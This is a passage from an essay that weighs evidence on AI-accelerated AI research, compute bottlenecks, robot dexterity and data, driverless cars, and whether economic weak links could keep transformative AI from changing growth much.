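Even these figures may overstate the loop's strength, because AI that speeds up engineers does not give them more chips. If labour accounts for about a third of research spending, a fourfold gain in productivity adds only about 3% per point, and the loop is more than five times too weak. Naam's range is therefore reasonable as an average for the period since early 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

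A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips. If the loop's strength is s, and it becomes self-sustaining at s = 1, the pace of progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop. Naam's range corresponds to s between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes progress 11 to 25% faster.

Naam's second argument concerns how long a task AI can handle, which METR measures by how long the task takes a person. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the benchmark estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure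 and 177 times Google's. When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times the internal figures.

A constant gap would only mean a delay. If task length doubles every four months, as it did in METR's original chart, a 33-fold gap equals about 20 months of progress and a 177-fold gap about 30. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

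Four months is a short record, and the success rate also depends on which tasks people give to AI. If staff hand over messier work as models improve, the rate can stay flat while the models get better. Some tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80%. Still, his data are good evidence against treating benchmark results as a measure of how much research AI can do alone.

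Naam still expects AI progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and admits that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. The economist Noah Smith, who published the first essay on his blog, adds that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Evidence for a stronger loop appeared in November 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified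 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

METR's public case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

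Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that scores from released models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. But METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for its conclusion.

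*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

A lasting speed-up of this size would be hard to reconcile with Naam's range. If AI causes 80% of a doubling in speed, progress is 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to s of about 0.44 in the model. The loop would then need to be 2.3 times as strong to sustain itself, not Naam's 5 to 10 times. With the estimate that includes other developers, it would need to be about four times as strong. These calculations probably understate the loop's strength. Training compute also raises scores, and its growth did not accelerate, so software must have sped up more than the scores did.

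But the higher pace may not last. A company gets a one-time boost when it starts using coding agents throughout its research, and the pace can then fall back as problems get harder. One year of data can't distinguish such a boost from a loop whose gains compound. Even on METR's figures, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though METR (2026), a note that shares two authors with the economics paper, says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

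Tom Davidson divides the loop into three stages, and in *Updates from METR report* (2026) he asks what METR's findings imply about each.

In the first stage, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because labour increased greatly while scores rose by only about as much as two years of progress at the past rate. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reaches a similar view from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and concise as the old, standard models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

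In the second stage, more labour produces more total research effort. Davidson changed his view of this stage only slightly, since a doubling of progress is weak evidence about whether compute will later become the limit. In the third stage, research effort produces better models. He now considers this link slightly stronger, partly because some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI. Overall, he finds an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but thinks it "could still go either way".

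### Whether compute limits research

The main dispute is about the second stage. AI research relies largely on experiments, which need chips. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and similar work, and 10% to final training runs. If AI supplied a hundred times as much labour while the number of chips stayed the same, many of the new researchers might sit idle, waiting for chips to run their experiments.

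The size of the gain depends on how well labour can replace compute. The table shows three simple assumptions, where L is labour and E is compute for experiments, both starting at 1.

| Assumption | Research effort | Gain from 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is useless without matching compute | the smaller of L and E | none |
| Labour helps, but scarce compute caps the gain | 2LE/(L + E) | about 2 times |
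| Labour can keep replacing compute | √(L × E) | 10 times |

The speed-up at Anthropic counts against the first assumption, because progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute. It can't settle the choice between the other two, because Davidson finds a cap at several times today's pace plausible, and a doubling would not have reached it yet. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labs replace one input with the other when their relative prices change, but the result was inconclusive.

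Compute could also limit progress in a second way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms have raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year in large training runs, but only about 1.5-fold in small ones. Some discoveries may therefore help only at a scale that nobody could afford before. If training runs stopped growing and only the slower rate remained, algorithms would take almost six years to provide the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute, compared with about two years at the threefold yearly rate assumed earlier.

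Cunningham and colleagues offer a less gloomy explanation. Researchers knew that compute was growing, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at their existing scale.

Better judgement could also stretch a fixed supply of chips, because a researcher who picks the right experiment first can skip the others. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which a model designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. By this measure, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

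On tasks like these, a lab could match the best of those experts with less than half the experimental compute. Eight tasks are a small sample, but the result is some evidence that AI can supply not only research labour but also judgement that saves compute.

Models did worse than people at judging research proposals without running any experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human researchers was 77%. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard because the experts may share the same mistakes, but a company relying on these models to choose its research programme would have reason to worry.

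METR's newer tests show a similar divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. One task was to design a new test of AI abilities, and METR staff judged none of the AI designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, researchers gave coding agents longer and more complex jobs between January and August 2026, but the agents still rarely did high-level planning (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

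This unevenness could make the acceleration temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, training still needs half as much as before, and further progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Progress would then slow but not stop, because people could keep working on the second process at their own pace, and AI might later learn to help with it.

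An experiment inside a leading lab could settle most of the dispute about compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measuring how much progress each team makes. Compute would be the limit if doubling labour alone added almost no progress and doubling compute alone added nearly as much as doubling both. The experiment would also have to test much larger differences, because the effect of doubling labour is a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it by a hundred.

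Hiring enough people for such an experiment would be expensive, but labs could use AI agents as the extra labour. A cheaper substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, though better informed than outsiders' guesses.

The outcome matters most if hardware progress stalls. The earlier calculation put the yearly chance of transformative AI at about 0.07% if chips stop improving and spending grows 3% a year, but it left out better algorithms. If compute limits research, research effort also grows about 3% a year, and software improves at the same rate when r is 1. Assuming the yearly chance falls in proportion to overall progress, it stays at about 0.07%, and in nearly 60% of futures the ability to build transformative AI is still permanently lost before anyone builds it.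 If AI labour can instead replace compute, algorithms can keep improving on existing chips, and a hardware standstill raises the probability of "never" far less.

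## Whether intelligence needs a body, and whether the economy needs robots

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so even a strong self-improvement loop might produce systems that excel at programming but can't do physical tasks such as cooking. Sceptics often call this the problem of embodiment, but they mean different things by the word. Some think a mind cannot exist without a body. Others think robots will not learn to use their hands, because nobody has the data to teach them. Others accept that machines can think, but doubt that they can transform the economy while people still do the physical work.

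### Whether a mind needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case for the body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), at a time when most AI programs followed explicit rules. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act intelligently, one has to notice what matters in a situation and ignore the rest.
2. Things matter to people because they have bodies, with needs and practised skills.
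3. Rules cannot do the same job, because a program would need further rules to decide which rules apply.
4. A computer without a body therefore cannot be generally intelligent.

Later authors applied the idea to language. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a program that knows only words to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown symbols. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that even abstract ideas grow out of bodily experience, as when people say that prices "rise". Bakshi uses both arguments to claim that general intelligence needs symbols connected to the world. The Gradient cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who holds that thinking exists to help a body survive and constantly adjusts to what the body senses and does.

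Language models are the best test of these arguments so far. Rodney Brooks has worked on robots for about half a century, and his companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he concedes that language models became fluent without the real-world experience researchers had long expected them to need. By December 2026 such models had also proved major mathematical conjectures, without bodily needs or any experience of handling objects.

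Dreyfus's defenders can answer that people with bodies wrote the training text, so the models' connection to the world comes from us. That is probably right, but it means a machine can manage without a body of its own, which was the main point in dispute. Training may also supply a rough substitute for needs, since the rewards in reinforcement learning make some features of a situation affect the model's behavior more than others.

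One could also say that an AI agent already has a kind of body. An agent that edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again acts on its surroundings and responds to what happens, much as Shanahan describes. Its surroundings are files, so it learns little about weight or friction, and it can undo most of its mistakes. If this counts as embodiment, the argument that intelligence needs a body no longer excludes present AI; if not, machines have done original mathematics without one.

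Neither answer proves that a bodiless machine could understand everything a person understands. But if some part of intelligence does need a physical body, engineers can try to build one. The philosophical argument supports "never" only if robots can't learn to use their bodies well.

### The case from touch

Brooks gives the best-known reasons to doubt that they will, at least with current methods. His argument concerns humanoid robots, which companies such as Tesla and Figure hope will take over manual jobs without any change to the workplace:

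1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them and keep the information that matters.
3. No comparable way exists to record, store and replay touch.
4. Robots that learn mainly from videos of human hands will therefore not become dexterous.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson's laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches, fumbled with them and took four times as long.

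A reader of Brooks's essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work and nursing require. Her case supports Brooks on manual work, but it also suggests that intelligence does not require a sense of touch.

The weak point is the inference that a machine must do a task the way people do. In September 2025, Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson set fifteen challenges for humanoid robots that any eight-year-old could do easily, and Brooks referred readers to them. Holson thought spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and using a key needed a hand with many fingers. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he also thought home robots were 15 years away.

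Within months the robotics company Physical Intelligence took up the challenge and solved the hardest task in three of Holson's five categories and the second-hardest in the other two. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson admitting that he was wrong and that the company had used "pure vision and pincer grippers". A camera can evidently replace touch in many tasks, perhaps because it shows the peanut butter spreading or the sock turning.

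A camera is less help to a robot that has to find keys at the bottom of a bag. Brooks mentions a task like this, and he is surely right that some jobs will require touch sensors. But engineers can build such sensors. A group at MIT has attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that a person can control the hand while it records what it touches. Holson has since set harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, where a robot has to take out the trash, or get into a car and buckle its own seat belt.

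Brooks expects plenty of capable robots within fifteen years, many with wheels instead of legs and simple grippers instead of hands. But he thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Each man's company would benefit if his forecast were right. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

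### A gap of 100,000 years

The other argument about robots is that there is too little data to train them. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of language and images. He compares this with the largest robot dataset reported at the time, which held about one year of data. If robots need as much data as language models, and companies keep collecting one year of data per year, a general-purpose robot is about 100,000 years away.

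Goldberg also explains why the obvious shortcuts are difficult. Simulations work well for flying and walking but badly for handling objects, because grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but the problem of recovering exact finger movements from flat images remains unsolved.

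The gap began to close within months. The robotics company Generalist gives people cheap wearable devices that record their hands as they work in homes, warehouses and factories. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the company had collected 270,000 hours of data and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, the collection had passed 500,000 hours, or 57 years.

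That is still about 1,750 times less than 100,000 years. If the collection doubled every six months, a little slower than it did over that winter, it would reach Goldberg's figure in about five and a half years. The recordings would also be affordable. At $20 an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, 100,000 years of them would cost about $17.5 billion, or roughly 2% of the $760 billion estimated earlier for AI investment in 2026. Generalist found that quality and variety matter more than volume, so a billion hours of folding towels would not be enough. Even so, a data shortage that money can fix within a decade or so would only slow progress.

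Robots may not need anything like 100,000 years of data. Generalist also found a scaling law for robot learning:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

Here L is the error in predicting the next movement on a given group of tasks, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants estimated from experiments. Every doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. If α were 0.1, each doubling would cut the error by 7%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data. More pretraining also raised success rates on real robots.

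Unlike the formula for text, this one doesn't include a minimum error. Generalist could describe its results without one, but a minimum may still exist. Model size also mattered, since a model with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while one with seven billion kept improving. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model could have mistaken its limit for a limit on robot learning in general.

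### What robots could do by 2026

Generalist's next model needed far less robot data than Goldberg's argument implies. *GEN-1* describes a system that learned first from people wearing the devices, with no robot data, and then from about one hour of robot data per task. The system succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 19% for models trained from scratch. It also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help.

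In August 2026 Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a newer model could attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting a few seconds. Other companies worked on transferring skills between robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, though it had no examples of those arms folding anything. Its success rate matched that of expert human operators controlling the arms remotely on their first attempt. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives the model's rate as 80% on T-shirts.

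*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that controls an entire humanoid, including its legs and five-fingered hands. The results in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* are much less even.

| Model | Task and conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Simple tasks, about an hour of robot data each | 99% |
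| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, one demonstration each | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | The same kind of tasks, five minutes of data each | 83% |
| π0.7 | Folding T-shirts on a robot with no folding data | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb with a five-fingered hand | 92% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Screwing one in | 36% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |

Robots with simple grippers have become very good at some short, repeated tasks, but humanoid hands still fail at many things a child can do. Robots also struggle with new tasks. When Physical Intelligence asked its robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot got only part of the way until someone talked it through the steps. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach a 99% success rate on every task it tried.

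Even a 99% success rate may be too low for a robot working alone. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so in eight hours it could fold almost 2,400 and would fail on about 24. A warehouse can tolerate that if someone is nearby. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, already runs package-sorting machines that drop a package a few times an hour, with human operators to help. In four years the machines have collected 22 years of data while earning money. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel, because working robots produce the data that makes them better.

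### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best evidence of how long it takes to get from an impressive demonstration to wide use. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. In 2009 Google started the driverless car project that became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

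Most forecasters expected self-driving cars to arrive sooner. According to an essay in The Gradient, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving that industry insiders had made since 1960, and all 27 whose dates had passed by 2023 were wrong. The essay quotes them as saying the industry had "comprehensively failed" to make AI drivers, which they took as a bad sign for AGI.

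The verdict is now out of date. As Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

Waymo's cars had a good average record but still mishandled rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

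A human driver who misreads a road closure causes a local problem, but thousands of self-driving cars running the same software may all make the same mistake. A regulator or a careful company therefore has reason to stop them all. Once engineers find a correction, though, every car can receive it.

Waymo's service is also still small. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so all the driverless miles in its safety analysis come to less than one ten-thousandth of a year's driving. People still help the cars remotely when something unfamiliar happens. In 1995 a van could handle 98% of a journey, and more than thirty years later the work on the remaining 2% isn't quite finished.

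Other robots could spread faster than driverless cars, because some of their mistakes, such as folding a box badly, hurt nobody, and factories can put them behind barriers. Homes will probably be harder than roads, since they vary more and have no traffic rules. Walking robots can also endanger people nearby. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it about eight times as heavy, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one that is walking. Household robots could therefore plausibly take decades to go from the first good demonstrations to widespread use. But driverless cars did arrive, so their history is a poor argument that robots never will.

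### How much of the economy is physical

If robots nevertheless stayed clumsy, growth would be highly unlikely to accelerate greatly, according to an article in The Gradient, because housing, health care, manufacturing and transport all depend on handling the physical world. The argument's premises are that the economy needs physical work, that office work can't replace it, and that machines won't be able to do it.

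The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2023 wage survey gives a rough measure of how much US work is physical. Construction, manufacturing, transport, repair, farming, cleaning, food service, personal care, care assistance and protective services made up about 44% of jobs and 30% of wages. Adding nurses, surgeons and other health professionals, whose work is partly physical, raises the wage share to about 40%. These figures count whole jobs, so they include the time a plumber spends diagnosing a problem. The share of physical jobs is higher in poor countries, and about a quarter of the world's workers are in farming.

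In the least favourable case for AI, the economy needs physical and office work in fixed proportions, AI does all the office work, and physical workers never become more productive. Output can then grow only as former office workers take up physical jobs. If they all did, physical workers would go from 44% of the workforce to 100%, and output would rise about 2.3-fold. Growth of 3% a year would produce the same increase in 28 years, so the gain would be large but not on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

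The assumption that physical workers never become more productive is very hard to defend. Around 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed. Today under 2% do, and they produce far more food. Most of this gain came from tractors and combine harvesters, which have nothing like a human hand. Employers also change the work to suit the machine. Brooks describes how shippers adopted soft packages that robots can pick up with suction cups, which is easier than building a robot that can grasp any box. An AI that did the work of engineers could design many more such machines and workplaces, and guide an inexperienced person through a repair step by step.

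AI could also work on robotics. Anyone who argues that physical work will hold back the economy forever has to show that even tireless AI engineers would never make robots good and cheap enough. The robotics results of 2026 make that hard to believe. Building the robots would take time, but the world already makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, most of them much heavier than a humanoid. An industry that size could build a billion robots in about eleven years.

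Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, so for him a lasting failure of robotics would mean that AGI never arrives. Such a failure would matter less under Karnofsky's definition, which AI could meet through science alone, because scientists need only a small part of the economy's physical labour. Laboratories have for decades used machines to move fluids between test tubes, which is The Gradient's example of a physical step that could hold up research. Slow experiments are a harder problem, because a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years even if AI designed the drug.

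## Whether very capable AI could leave the economy much as it is

Physical work is one case of a wider problem. Almost everything people buy depends on many tasks, and speeding up most of them achieves little if the rest stay slow. A weak link is a task that nobody can automate and that limits the output of everything that depends on it. If enough weak links last forever, AI could do most of the work people do today while the economy kept growing at about its usual rate.

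### The string quartet and the computer

The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a Schubert string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Schubert's time. Meanwhile, factories became far more productive and raised wages, so concert halls had to pay musicians more too. The Gradient uses this mechanism, which economists call the Baumol effect, to explain why televisions and food have become cheap while health care and education take a growing share of income. The more people spend on work that hardly becomes more productive, the more the growth of the whole economy depends on that work.

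Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in 2017. In their model, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", even when AI automates much of research.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds the best historical evidence. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, while electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet came into use. Either these inventions hardly changed the growth rate or, as Jones also suggests, growth would have slowed without them. In the second case, AI might simply keep growth at 2% for a few more decades.

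### What free work would add

Suppose AI takes over 80% of an economy's tasks overnight at no cost, and everyone who did them moves to the remaining 20%. Each remaining task then has five times as many workers. If the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, output rises fivefold. That equals about six years of growth at 30% a year, or 54 years at 3%. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks.

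Fixed proportions are the harshest assumption. People can often use more of what has become cheap and less of what remains expensive, as when they play a recording instead of hiring a quartet. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions and higher when one task can more easily make up for another. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give a formula in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that, for σ below 1, amounts to

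gain in output = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where f is the share of tasks left to people and all other tasks cost nothing.

| Share of tasks AI does for free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

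The largest numbers are unrealistic, because AI needs chips and energy and will never be quite free. If it could supply only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise no more than tenfold, even if everything were automated. The right column is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, but those estimates partly reflect automation itself, so the value for how easily one task replaces another is probably lower.

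*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that US output would rise by only about 19% if AI did all cognitive work, without limit and for free. It assumes that cognitive work makes up a third of output and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. It also assumes that every other task keeps the workers it already has. If the displaced workers moved into those tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be about 78%. Retraining accountants as electricians takes years, so the economy would probably start near the first figure and move towards the second.

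### When the automated share keeps rising

Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, output at least doubles, whether that share falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Suppose the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, AI already does 80% of them, and it takes over another two percentage points every year. Output then grows by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect the biggest gains near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

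Other paths are much less dramatic. If AI takes over 5% of the tasks people still do each year, automation is never complete, and output grows about 5% a year indefinitely. If automation stops permanently with 5% of tasks left, output rises to 20 times its starting level and then grows slowly.

Jones and Tonetti used US data since 1950 to estimate how quickly machines took over tasks and how much faster machines improved than people, then simulated all three outcomes. In their model, automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

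The slow result depends on shaky data. Nobody has kept a record of which tasks machines took over and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than at least 3.6.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where profits are largest. Coey also objects that the model has no digital workers whom investors could multiply. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which machines improve as they gather data, and automation outpaces the Baumol effect until, in the limit, people have nothing left to do. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic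 growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, partly because automation would happen earlier than they assume.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, but they base this more on institutions than on formulas. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not like a new species.

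*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, separates the invention of AI methods from the building of applications and from adoption, and argues that each stage has its own speed limit. In programming, for example, language models are the invention and AI code editors are the application. Adoption starts with individuals who make simple apps, and may end with software tailored to each person.

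A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't count that as adoption. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share rose sharply once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a better product can remove some barriers quickly. Other barriers have lasted for decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

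Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because better software does not change laws or reorganise hospitals, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a break. New companies run largely by AI might also avoid the slow work of changing old ones, though they would still have to get the same licences and win over the same customers.

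None of this is an argument that transformative AI will never arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology" and say that human and organisational change will limit its pace. They forecast change over decades and do not claim to see beyond that.

### Permission, tacit knowledge and lawyers

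Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, give a longer list of obstacles in their essay for The Gradient. Societies often decline to use technology they already have. London's Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although machines that could do at least part of their work have existed for decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s. Regulation also slows housing, energy, transport and health care, which make up more than a third of the US economy.

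Much useful knowledge has also never been written down. Experienced cooks and managers know things they perhaps could not explain. AI may have to learn these things on the job, but few people would let it practise by running a multinational company or teaching a child to swim.

AI can also create work. A resident who opposes a new building can use it to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, and someone then has to answer it. Other uses may be only slightly better than what they replace, like ordering kiosks in fast-food restaurants.

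These examples make a long delay believable. But most describe choices by particular cities, countries or professions, and others can choose differently. France, for example, gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. AI could also help answer the 1,000-page objection. To block transformative AI permanently, the obstacles would have to hold in every large economy, even if the first country to remove them would become much richer.

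The lowest well-known forecast of AI's effect comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he estimated that AI could profitably take over a little under 5% of the economy's work within ten years, and would cut the cost of that work by about 15% on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report this as less than 0.1 percentage points a year of growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). They add that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

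Acemoglu's estimate made sense for the chatbots of its time, which helped people write letters and answer customers. It did not cover agents that do long programming jobs on their own, and it assumed that the share of tasks AI could do would stay fixed, when that share was about to rise. The estimate covers only the decade to about 2034, so it could still turn out right if adoption is slow enough, but it has no bearing on what AI will do by 2100.

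### If AI can do everything

Erdil and Besiroglu answer the weak-link argument by arguing that labor is scarce today because investment can add machines but not workers. If AI can replace workers, an economy can build AI workers and use their output to build still more. They assume that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which puts the hardware for one digital worker at about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow more than 30% a year without any new technology. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the calculation no longer gives growth that fast at 2023 prices, though chips have become cheaper since. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

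Limits on land and energy would eventually stop such growth, but perhaps not soon. Buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times the energy people use. Even without greater efficiency, output could therefore grow at least fiftyfold, which would take 15 years at 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu concede that weak links could prevent explosive growth if, for example, people still had to do 25% of tasks and σ were about one third. The formula then gives an eightfold gain, and growth would average less than 30% a year if that gain took more than eight years. They consider those values unfavourable but possible, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

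*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can. If it can, the only weak links left are tasks that people want other people to do, such as playing football, hearing a confession or judging a crime. The Gradient expects a growing "human premium" on such work.

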